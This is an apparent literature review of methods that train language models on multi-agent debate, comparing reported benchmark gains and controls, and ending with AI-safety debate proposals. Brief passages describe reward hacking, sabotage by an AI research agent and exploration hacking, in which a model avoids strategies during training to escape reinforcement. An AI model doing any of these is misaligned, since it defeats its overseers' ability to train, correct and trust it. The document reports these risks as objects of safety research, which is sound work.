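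The other comparison varied which questions went into training. When trained only on questions where the agents had at first disagreed, the three models scored 51.6%, 62.7% and 72.5%. Adding the questions where all the agents agreed at once raised the scores by an average of 4.4 points, to the 55.9%, 69.5% and 74.7% in the table. The agents didn't debate these extra questions, and the pseudo-label was their unanimous vote. A substantial part of the final gain therefore came from questions whose labels didn't depend on debate. The full set was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show that undebated questions are better training material than debated ones.

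### Transfer to other subjects, and forgetting

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the students learned general reasoning, because training on one dataset raised accuracy on others. They report an average gain of 5.8% on other benchmarks, but they also describe that figure as the average gain on GSM-Plus after training on GSM8K, where their own results for the six models average 5.1 points. The average gain is 2.5 points across all combinations of training and test data, and 1.9 points on the tests outside mathematics (two sets of science questions and one of commonsense questions).

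The choice of baseline may again explain some of that gain. The 5.1-point transfer to GSM-Plus is almost exactly the five-point difference between the solo and no-exchange scores, so the average transfer is about zero when measured from the higher of the two. Among the three smallest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, some results were above that higher baseline and others below it, with no obvious pattern.

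A second cycle of training mostly didn't help, and sometimes it made the models worse. Srivastava and colleagues report an average loss of 0.9 points for larger models and 1.6 for smaller ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites abilities a model already had. They report that the smallest Qwen model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus, but in the detailed results its best second-cycle score is 5.8 points below its first-cycle score.

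They traced the problem to a high sampling temperature. They used KL divergence to measure how far the smallest model's probabilities moved between cycles. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every word, and it grows as those probabilities differ. It was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.19 at 0.4, and at the lower temperature accuracy on GSM-Plus stayed within 0.9 points of its first-cycle level. They therefore lowered the temperature from 0.7 in the first cycle to 0.3 afterwards for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and report that this recovered up to 76% of the lost performance.

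Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In the first cycle, Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.1% on GSM8K after 5,000 training steps at a temperature of 0.2, and 21.5% at 0.8. After 10,000 steps, it scored about 3% at either temperature. The larger Llama model's results were the opposite of what the explanation predicts. After 10,000 steps, it still scored 85.2% at the higher temperature but only 0.2% at the lower one. A trainer with no answer key might easily spot a collapse that large, but a five-point loss would be much harder to notice.

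### AgentArk: answers, varied solutions and individual steps

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) want a single model to learn the habits that make a debate useful, such as checking a step and going back to fix it, because they think learning a team's final answers isn't enough. In *AgentArk*, they compare three ways of teaching these habits.

The debates have five agents and up to three rounds. The teams mostly consist of copies of a large model, Qwen3-32B or Gemma3-27B, and the students have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Another model compares each agent's final answer with the answer key, and only solutions with correct answers are kept. Solutions that were wrong at first and then corrected get priority. The method therefore uses an answer key and, in most runs, a teacher stronger than the student.

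The simplest level is supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning that led to the right answer. The next level trains the student on several solutions to each question. A 72-billion-parameter model picks out correct solutions that differ in structure, such as in how they break up the problem. The method skips any question that fewer than two agents solved. Using varied solutions addresses the similarity that Subramaniam and colleagues had noticed among debate answers.

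The deepest level, process-aware distillation, trains a process reward model to score each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary verifier scores only the result. The reward model learns to score a step that fits the team's consensus higher than steps taken from other agents' reasoning. The student then writes groups of solutions, the reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the student. Reward hacking is again possible because the student's reward now comes from a trained model instead of directly from the answer key.

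The table shows the student's accuracy on GSM8K when it answers alone, after training on GSM8K debates among copies of Qwen3-32B. The "answers only" column shows a baseline where the student trains only on questions and official answers, without debates or reasoning.

| Student | Untrained | Answers only | Debate reasoning | Varied solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
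| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.8% over a single agent and a maximum of 30%. The 30% appears to be relative, since it fits Gemma-7B's rise of 15.2 points, from 51.1% to 66.3%. Gemma gained far more than the other students, for which step rewards added between 0.9 and 1.6 points. Those smaller gains are about one standard error on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, although every student improved.

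Student size doesn't explain the pattern. Gemma-7B is one of the larger students but started with the second-lowest score, so it had plenty of room to improve. The smallest student gained 6.7 points from varied solutions but lost 2.9 from plain debate reasoning. The strongest student scored lower after both kinds of imitation, perhaps because it already solved most of the problems in its own way and was now copying other models' methods. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of debaters to ten and twenty, only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model benefited, and only modestly.

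Step rewards also take much more compute. For a student with 8 billion parameters, training took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, compared with eight hours on one GPU for varied solutions. Varied solutions also gave better results for four of the five students. Luo and colleagues prefer step rewards for their consistency, and no student in the table got worse with them. Their test gives little support to their conclusion that a larger reward model matters more than a larger student. Replacing a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion changed the average GSM8K score by less than 0.1 points for either size of student.

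### Habits that spread further than the mathematics

Step rewards raised Gemma's GSM8K score to 63.4% when its training questions came from medical exams, slightly above the 63.1% it reached when they came from GSM8K's own school mathematics. Luo and colleagues take such results as a sign that students acquire transferable reasoning. That's possible, but debates about medicine can't have taught Gemma much arithmetic. It may have learned to write out its working in full, or to put the final answer where the grading program checks for it, and a model that starts from 51% could gain a lot from either.

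Luo and colleagues also asked another language model to rate the students' reasoning. With step rewards, the score for checking intermediate results rose from 2.41 to 4.07 and the score for coherence from 1.88 to 3.96. If the student was Qwen3-0.6B, as in the accompanying analysis, it learned to write like a model that checks its work, but its accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.9 points in the main experiment.

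### Without a stronger teacher

Most of these students learned from debates among models several times their size, so their gains may come more from the teachers' ability than from debate. In one set of runs, Qwen3-8B learned from debates among copies of itself. It scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training. After training on GSM8K, it scored 87.1% with debate reasoning, 86.4% with varied solutions and 88.4% with step rewards. Only step rewards improved the score, by 0.25 points, and that method also had an answer key. The high starting score left little room for improvement, and a harder test might have shown more, but the model's medical score, which started at 59.7%, didn't measurably improve either.

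AgentArk has no control trained on the same number of solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote without debate, so its results can't separate the effect of debate from the effect of the teacher. Luo and colleagues did compare step rewards with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own solutions, and report gains on GSM8K of 1.62% for step rewards and 0.99% for self-distillation. The debate-trained student also had the larger teacher, so the difference of about 0.6 could come from either. They also trained a student on solutions from majority voting, in which the copies don't exchange answers, and report that it improved too.

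On GSM8K, training on answers alone lowered the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen students by 11.7 and 6.8 points. This is a weak baseline for math because it teaches a model to skip the working that makes it accurate, so almost any training with written solutions should beat it. Multiple-choice medical questions depend less on working, and training on answers alone did better there than training on debates. After training on medical questions, the five students' scores rose by an average of 5.7 points with answers alone and 2.6 points with step rewards from the Qwen3-32B debates. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, went from 42.3% to 49.5% with answers alone and to 44.5% with the debates.

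## Reinforcement learning on debates for a single model

Some methods keep the discussion in the training examples, unlike those in the previous section. The model trains on turns in which it has just read another answer, and is then tested alone. MAPoRL trained models only on such turns, and they answered no better by themselves. Papers on two later methods do report standalone gains. One of these papers, on self-debate reinforcement learning, also includes a control that most of this research lacks, a model given the same reinforcement learning without the debate turns.

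### MACA: learning from the majority

MACA (multi-agent consensus alignment) is the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, which Ankur Samanta and colleagues at Meta first released in September 2025. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The majority answer in the second round serves as the pseudo-label in place of an answer key, and training treats the responses that match it as better than those that don't.

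Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on these labels. SFT imitates the majority's responses. GRPO has the model write new responses and gives each a reward of 1 if it reaches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. DPO pairs majority responses with minority ones. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses the same labels without pairing. If r is again the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained model relative to the starting model, KTO's loss is −log σ(βr) for a majority response and −log σ(−βr) for a minority one, with weights that stop the larger group from dominating. In the standard version, the training prompt includes the other copies' first answers.

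In the train-timetable example, suppose the second answers are 95, 95 and 175 minutes. DPO then trains the model to prefer the two correct responses to the wrong one. If B and C keep 175 and A keeps 95, DPO trains the model to prefer the two wrong responses to the correct one. If all three agree, there is no pair to train on. Across 742 problems from several models and datasets, 68.0% of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of minority responses, so most preferences favored the correct response.

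The experiments used four small models and 1,500 training questions each from MATH, GSM8K and MathQA, which has multiple-choice word problems. To save memory, Samanta and colleagues stored the weights at low precision (4-bit quantisation), trained small adapters, and cut off every response at 256 tokens. The table gives accuracy before and after DPO, which had the best average results of the four objectives when the models answered alone. The margins are standard deviations over three runs.

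| Model and test | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Debating, untrained | Debating, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 23.5 ± 2.3 | 32.4 | 42.6 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 43.9 ± 1.9 | 49.6 | 58.5 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 5.0 | 20.9 ± 0.5 | 24.2 | 28.3 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 40.7 ± 0.1 | 37.8 | 51.9 ± 1.7 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 65.0 ± 1.7 | 65.6 | 71.7 ± 3.0 |
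| Llama-3B, MathQA | 23.9 | 45.0 ± 2.2 | 21.6 | 63.1 ± 1.9 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 ± 1.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 ± 1.7 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 76.9 ± 0.4 | 79.6 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |
| Phi-4B, MathQA | 34.9 | 33.9 ± 0.5 | 49.6 | 51.4 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 32.8 | 59.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 74.0 | 81.9 ± 1.5 |
| Llama-8B, MathQA | 29.7 | 51.2 ± 0.2 | 44.6 | 69.3 ± 1.6 |

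On average, accuracy rose by 13.9 points for a model answering alone and by 12.8 points for a debating team. Almost all of the team's improvement could therefore have come from better individual answers. KTO raised standalone accuracy by 11.5 points on average and GRPO by 5.9, while SFT lowered it by about a point. Phi-4B was an exception on MATH and MathQA, where GRPO improved its standalone accuracy but DPO didn't.

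Samanta and colleagues show voting accuracy mostly in plots. A vote among the trained model's independent answers was more accurate than a vote among the untrained model's, for any number of answers up to 20 per question.

### How much of the gain came from finishing in time

Untrained Qwen-2B scored 5.0% on MathQA and 3.8% on CommonsenseQA, although both tests have five options per question and random guessing would score 20%. The model often gave no readable answer. About three quarters of its responses on CommonsenseQA, and more than four fifths on MATH, were cut off at the 256-token limit. Training that favours responses with a final answer would raise these scores even if the model's reasoning stayed the same.

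Samanta and colleagues trained two of the models on all three sets together and tested them on six benchmarks, three of which were not used in training. They repeated the test on five of the six with a limit of 512 tokens. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Qwen-2B, 256 tokens | Qwen-2B, 512 tokens | Llama-3B, 256 tokens | Llama-3B, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 10.4 → 22.6 | 32.8 → 48.4 | 32.0 → 53.2 | 60.8 → 67.2 |
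| GSM8K | 27.0 → 54.8 | 47.4 → 72.0 | 69.6 → 80.4 | 76.8 → 76.6 |
| MathQA | 7.4 → 28.8 | 18.8 → 41.0 | 24.6 → 46.2 | 43.0 → 54.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 48.3 → 76.0 | 53.7 → 73.7 | 71.3 → 78.4 | 78.0 → 81.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.5 → 16.8 | 12.5 → 23.7 | 0.7 → 11.4 | 9.2 → 23.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.8 → 63.4 | – | 53.0 → 64.0 | – |

Llama-3B's average gain on the five repeated tests fell from 14.3 points to 7.0, and its gain on GSM8K disappeared. Qwen-2B kept 18.7 points of its 21.1-point gain. The GPQA results, which Samanta and colleagues present as generalisation to an unseen subject, are weak evidence of it because even the trained models scored slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

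Samanta and colleagues estimate that between 69% and 100% of the gains came from better reasoning, and the rest from finishing within the token limit. Their results for Llama-3B contradict this estimate. They attribute only 0.2 points of its gain on MATH to finishing within the limit, but doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score by almost 29 points.

The strictest check removed both restrictions by running the models at full precision with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached. Training raised Qwen-2B from 50.8% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 48.2% to 54.4% on MATH, and Llama-3B from 45.1% to 60.9% on MathQA. Training therefore did more than help the models finish within the token limit, though the gain on MATH was less than half of the 15.2 points measured under the restrictions. It isn't clear whether the unrestricted scores come from single answers or from votes.

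### Do the debates make better labels?

Samanta and colleagues also trained the models with an answer key in place of the majority's answer. With DPO, the majority's labels gave higher standalone accuracy in six of eight comparisons and were 2.3 points better on average. They take this as a sign that debate can replace an answer key. But if training worked mainly by showing the model which answers were correct, labels that are often wrong shouldn't do better than the key. More likely, much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its responses and put its answer where the grading program looks. Training with either kind of label rewards this, because a response that stops mid-sentence matches neither the majority nor the key.

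Another comparison bears more directly on debate. Both versions use DPO, but one takes its labels and responses from a vote over the first, independent answers, and the other takes them from the debate. The scores are for a model answering alone. They aren't comparable with the main results because they come from a separate set of tests, where scores before training were higher.

| Model | MATH, untrained | MATH, vote | MATH, debate | GSM8K, untrained | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, debate |
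|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 9.4 | 11.7 ± 1.1 | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 26.4 | 42.3 ± 3.4 | 50.2 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-3B | 40.2 | 43.6 ± 0.2 | 52.7 ± 0.7 | 72.8 | 74.4 ± 0.8 | 76.5 ± 0.3 |
| Phi-4B | 39.8 | 39.9 ± 0.5 | 46.7 ± 0.2 | 76.4 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 83.7 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-8B | 36.0 | 39.7 ± 0.6 | 53.1 ± 0.8 | 67.8 | 80.7 ± 1.2 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |

Training on debates gave higher accuracy than training on plain votes in all eight comparisons, by 7.6 points on average. This is the strongest result in favour of debate data in MACA, but debate had a larger budget. Each debate produced six responses, while the vote used three. Training on debates took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours, compared with at most 0.58 for the vote. The training algorithm also made a large difference. GRPO with labels from the plain vote did slightly better than debate for Qwen-2B, but lowered Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K by 22.3 points.

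It isn't obvious why the debate responses were better training material. On GSM8K, debate lowered the untrained Llama-3B's accuracy from 57.3% in its first answers to 49.2% in its second. Perhaps the debates left more disagreements to learn from, or the revised answers were shorter and more often complete.

Reading the other answers during training doesn't seem to be the reason. Samanta and colleagues ran a version of the DPO training without the other copies' answers in the prompt. Including those answers had no clear effect on how well the models answered alone. The average accuracy of a first answer fell by 0.4 points, and the eight individual differences ranged from −3.5 to +1.9. Including them did make the models better at using other answers, raising the accuracy of individual answers after discussion by 2.3 points.

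### Why a reward for agreement sharpens a model

A reward for matching the majority pushes a model towards the answer it already gives most often. The GRPO version of MACA shows how. Training tries to maximise the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a smaller λ lets the model move further. For a single question, the best possible result has a simple form. The probability of every response that reaches the majority answer grows by a factor of e^(1/λ), and then all the probabilities shrink in proportion until they add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

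p′ = p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

If λ = 0.5 and the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time before training, it gives that answer 83% of the time afterward. This more than doubles accuracy on the question if the answer is correct, but if it is wrong, a correct answer that appeared 30% of the time before training drops to about 8%.

Two responses that reach the majority answer keep the same odds relative to each other, so sound reasoning gains nothing over a lucky guess. And a solution that the model would never have written still has a probability of zero. The model has become more certain, but it has no new way of solving the problem. (The formula treats each question separately. In practice, training on one question also changes the answers to others, so a method that works on one problem could become more common on similar ones.)

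Samanta and colleagues report several results that fit this account. At full precision and without the token limit, the share of Qwen-2B's answers to GSM8K that matched its own most common answer rose from 51.4% to 76.4%, almost exactly in step with its accuracy. During training, the probability of minority responses fell sharply, while that of majority responses stayed level or rose slightly. Repeating the cycle added little. Llama-8B's standalone score on GSM8K rose from 57.9% to 77.0% in the first cycle, then to 77.9% and 78.8% in the next two.

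Sharpening shouldn't raise the share of questions on which at least one of 20 attempts is correct, but Samanta and colleagues report that this share rose by as much as 22.4 points on MATH, which seems to count against the sharpening explanation. The token limit complicates this measure too, because a model that finishes more of its attempts within the limit has more chances to be right. A model that can't solve the problems at all gains nothing from agreement. With the 256-token limit, Qwen-2B solved none of the problems in a harder competition set before or after training.

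Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a reasonably competent starting model and could amplify that model's existing biases. These risks come from the reward, and basing it on known correct answers would remove most of them.

### Self-debate reinforcement learning

Self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, uses an answer key. The first turn uses the same reinforcement learning as the example in the first section. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and each solution receives a reward of +1 or −1. The training algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Training keeps only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

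SDRL then adds a debate turn for half of each batch of 256 problems. It picks two of the eight solutions and shows them to the model, one as its own previous answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks the model to list the conflicts between them, find the incorrect steps, and either defend its answer or switch. The model writes four or eight of these second answers. Each again receives a reward of +1 or −1, and training compares these answers only with one another. Both turns update the same weights.

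There are two ways to pick the pair of solutions. Random pairing takes any two, which may agree. Frequency pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two always conflict. Their order is random because the most common answer is usually right, and if it always appeared in the same position, the model could learn to choose whichever answer was there. Both answers can be wrong if the correct one was less common, and the model then has to solve the problem from scratch.

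Liu and colleagues justify the debate turn with a mathematical model of belief. An agent holds a number of imaginary votes for each possible answer, and its belief p is the share of them on the correct one. When it reads other agents' answers, it adds votes for those answers. If the others are on average as likely to be right as it is, this leaves p unchanged in expectation, so discussion alone achieves nothing. But the agent also adds m votes based on its own critique of the arguments. If it places more than its current share of them on the correct answer, p is expected to rise by

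δ / (A + C)

where δ is the expected number of critique votes on the correct answer minus mp, A is the number of votes held so far, and C is the number added in the round.

For example, an agent with 10 votes and a belief of 0.5 reads five answers and adds two critique votes. If on average 1.6 of those two votes go to the correct answer, δ is 0.6 and belief rises by 0.6/17, or 3.5 percentage points. With the same δ in the next round, belief rises by only 2.5 points, because the agent starts that round with 17 votes. This is a reason to train the critique and keep debates short, but not to expect a better first answer, since the agent writes that answer before there is anything to criticise.

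### The same training with and without debate turns

The control model was trained with DAPO on the same set of mathematics problems for the same 200 steps, but without the debate turns. Liu and colleagues don't give error margins for their standalone scores. The margins in the table are upper limits on the standard error from random sampling, calculated from the number of answers. There were four answers to each of 500 MATH questions, and 32 to each of 40 AMC questions and each year's 30 AIME questions. (AMC and AIME are American school mathematics competitions, and AIME is harder.) The margins don't include variation between training runs.

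| Model and training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average | Average, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no debate turns | 64.5 ± 1.1 | 48.5 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 0.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, random pairs | 65.1 ± 1.1 | 48.1 ± 1.4 | 9.9 ± 1.0 | 4.8 ± 0.7 | 32.0 ± 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, frequency pairs | 65.5 ± 1.1 | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 9.7 ± 1.0 | 4.1 ± 0.6 | 32.3 ± 0.5 | 37.4 |
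| Qwen3-4B, no debate turns | 82.9 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 1.3 | 24.8 ± 1.4 | 24.9 ± 1.4 | 51.1 ± 0.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, random pairs | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 72.3 ± 1.3 | 25.9 ± 1.4 | 20.4 ± 1.3 | 50.6 ± 0.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, frequency pairs | 82.2 ± 0.9 | 74.2 ± 1.2 | 26.6 ± 1.4 | 26.6 ± 1.4 | 52.4 ± 0.6 | 60.2 |

With frequency pairs, debate turns raised standalone accuracy by 1.5 points for the smaller model (standard error at most 0.7) and 1.3 points for the larger one (at most 0.9). With random pairs, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger one lost 0.5. None of these four differences is large enough to be convincing. Random pairing also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 by 4.5 points, more than sampling error readily explains, so two training runs can probably differ by several points on a single test for reasons unrelated to debate.

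SDRL also involved more training. The debate turns add about a quarter to the number of responses in each batch for the smaller model and about half for the larger one, and the model receives more updates. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a shorter, 125-step run on Qwen3-4B. Based on the nominal batch sizes, that run used slightly fewer responses than the 200-step control, so the two training budgets are close to matched.

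After the shorter run, a team of five copies scored 55.8% following one round of debate, compared with 52.9% for copies of the control. A vote over their first answers scored 51.8%, compared with 52.8% for the control. These scores come from votes rather than single answers, and the one-point difference in first answers could easily be chance. Still, with roughly equal compute, training on the debate turns made the model better at debating but didn't measurably improve the answers it wrote beforehand.

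The full run has a similar pattern. With frequency pairs, Qwen3-4B's team beat the control team by 4.8 points after debate, but by only 1.4 points in the vote over first answers. Training raised the share of answers that changed from wrong to right during debate from 5.3% to 9.4%, and lowered the share that changed from right to wrong from 3.3% to 2.2%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models trained on mathematics on four sets of questions from other fields, including commonsense and medicine. The vote over first answers beat the control's by 1.2 points with random pairs and 1.7 points with frequency pairs. Most of this gain came from one set based on people's preferences between chatbot responses. On the medical questions, frequency pairing made this vote slightly worse.

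### MADA-RL, where only the critics read other answers

MADA-RL, which Pulici and colleagues released in July 2026, can't show whether debate turns help a model answer alone, because the generators they tested alone had trained without debate. Testing the critics with only the question as input would be more useful.

Pulici and colleagues' baselines suggest a reason for the generators' small standalone gain. They retrained both STILL-3 and DeepScaleR with adapters on each model's original data. Each agent's adapter has 18.5 million trainable parameters, and the six together have 110 million, about 6% of the base model's 1.78 billion.

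| Model | Alone | In a team |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 36.1 ± 0.3 | 39.9 ± 0.3 |
| MADA-RL, adapters | 36.7 ± 0.3 | 41.9 ± 0.3 |
| DeepScaleR, adapters | 36.9 ± 0.4 | 40.5 ± 0.4 |
| STILL-3, adapters | 36.3 ± 0.4 | 41.3 ± 0.4 |
| DeepScaleR, full training | 39.3 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.3 |
| STILL-3, full training | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 43.1 ± 0.4 |

All three models trained with adapters gained less than a point when answering alone, while both models trained without adapters gained more than three. Pulici and colleagues attribute the stronger models' advantage to their larger datasets. But the adapter versions used the same datasets and lost most of the advantage, so adapters may have held back standalone accuracy.

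In a team, MADA-RL beat the adapter version of DeepScaleR by 1.4 points (p = 0.015) and did not differ significantly from the adapter version of STILL-3. Four other published models with the same base scored 35.2% to 36.2% alone and 39.4% to 40.4% in a team. When Pulici and colleagues trained critics without the term that compares them with the generators, the team's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). They acknowledge that they haven't compared their team with voting at an equal budget.

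### Why reading rival answers might improve a first answer

Debate may help by strengthening the training signal on hard questions. If a model solves a problem only once in eight attempts, most of those attempts provide little signal. If it then sees the correct solution in a debate turn, half of its second answers might be correct. With rewards scaled as in GRPO, the absolute values of the eight scores sum to 16√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct answers. This total is 5.3 when one answer in eight is correct and 8 when half are, so the debate turn provides a stronger signal.

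SDRL discards a problem before any debate if all eight first solutions are wrong, so debate can add signal only on problems the model occasionally solves. Liu and colleagues also found that debates on the training problems became easier over time. More and more groups of second answers therefore had identical rewards and dropped out, which reduced the extra signal. The paper reports no ablation that separates the effect of this signal from the other mechanisms. A suitable control would generate the same number of extra responses to the same hard problems without showing the model any earlier solutions.

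Practice at finding errors might also explain the gains, since a model that learns to spot a bad step in someone else's solution might avoid that step in its own. Liu and colleagues had another language model grade the critiques, and the average score rose from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 9, so the critiques did improve. It is less clear whether this practice also improves first answers. Frequency pairs always conflict, so they should give more of it than random pairs. Standalone scores were higher with frequency pairs by 0.3 points for one model and 1.8 for the other, with standard errors of up to 0.7 and 0.9. In a more direct test in MACA, including rival answers in the training prompt had no clear effect on first answers.

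Greater consistency is the explanation with the most evidence in MACA, where agreement and accuracy rose together. But no ablation holds consistency fixed. Debate also did better than a plain vote even though both reward agreement, which suggests that consistency isn't the whole explanation.

The idea that debate turns only make the model settle on its most common answer explains SDRL's results less well. If that were all they did, single-answer scores should improve and scores by vote should stay about the same. With frequency pairs, Qwen3-4B's average score by vote rose by 4.0 points, three times as much as its single-answer score. More than half of that rise came from AIME 2025, where a 9.4-point difference is about three questions.

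## What safety-motivated debate training rewards, and why the first answer matters

SDRL and MADA-RL use an answer key to reward a model, and MACA uses the majority's answer instead. Researchers who study judged debate for AI safety are interested in questions that have no answer key and on which the models' agreement can't be trusted. They hope that a person, or a weaker model that people trust, can still give a useful reward after hearing two strong models argue. The problem of supervising a system on work the supervisor can't check unaided is called scalable oversight.

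### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how a person can supervise them. A model can learn some tasks by imitating a person. Others, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard for a person to do but easy to judge, so a model can learn them from the person's judgments. Supervision is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out a flaw, but its criticism might be mistaken, and so might the reply. A debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point that the person can check.

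In the simplest version, two copies of a model see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the model trains by self-play, taking both sides, as AlphaZero did to master Go. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can count the score to see who won after two equally strong copies play the game to the end.

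Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the last disputed point, rather than compare every destination.

A result from complexity theory shows how much a weak judge could gain in principle. Suppose the judge is a fast procedure H that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice makes one statement x about the question q, trying to get a yes, and Bob makes one reply y, trying to get a no. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

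∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge who only checks one model's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

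Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are up to 2²⁰ (about a million). She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks. After twenty halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false claim about a million numbers with some arithmetic and one primality test.

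The theorem assumes perfect players with unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) weaken that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their protocols, the player arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its strategies must run within a set time. They offer this result as a justification for training by self-play, but it doesn't show that training will find the winning strategy or that a human judge will behave like H.

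Irving and colleagues treat the complexity results as analogies. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. If it is, they hope that both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

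Irving and colleagues also describe ways this could fail. Judges may believe whatever they want to hear. Both players might become honest, stop being able to expose lies, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. The method also trains a model to be convincing, which the researchers admit sounds dangerous. Their main protection is to reward the opponent for exposing anything misleading.

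### Why the trained model can answer without a debate

Irving and colleagues note that at test time a debate can stop once the players have stated their answers. This follows from the rules of judged debate, which commit players to their answers before the argument begins. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because his proposal was enough to defeat Alaska. In a multi-agent debate, the agents revise their answers as they read, so stopping early may lose an improvement.

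The argument therefore can't improve the answer that started it, and can only change which answer gets the reward, and so which answer the model is likely to give next time. In the terms used earlier, there is no gain from discussion, T₁ − V₁, so the relevant measure is S₁, the accuracy of a first answer.

The opponent is then like the value function in PPO, which helps with training and isn't needed afterwards. A model that must learn to argue as well as answer may need more capacity than one trained only to answer, and developers may avoid a method that makes their models weaker. Irving and colleagues make the PPO comparison in response to this worry, and point out that many training methods need an auxiliary network that the finished system doesn't use. They also suggest that a strong model might learn to raise objections to its own answer internally, and it would then keep a benefit of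 debate without needing an opponent. The mixed results on whether debate turns improve first answers are a reason not to take this conjecture for granted.

But the case for judged debate doesn't depend on that conjecture. MAPoRL left the first turn out of training, so training gave its agents little reward for answering better alone. In the 2018 game, the opening answer is a move, so the verdict directly rewards or penalises it. That could improve a model's first answers even if the model learned nothing from reading its opponent's arguments.

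Some safety researchers would keep debates running after deployment, for a different reason. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that a developer might one day make for the safety of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results. Their argument needs four claims:

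- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small during deployment.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Training alone can't support the third claim, because the agent will meet new kinds of questions and might behave differently once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues would therefore put every answer and action through a debate and regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. The continued debates are meant to keep the agent's first answers honest, meaning correct. Debate also serves as a filter only for research papers written by the agent, which must pass several debates in a row before anyone uses them.

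Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong argument of this kind yet. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Another is that a debater may make an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. They have a protocol that they believe handles such arguments, but they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking.

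### What an answer key removes

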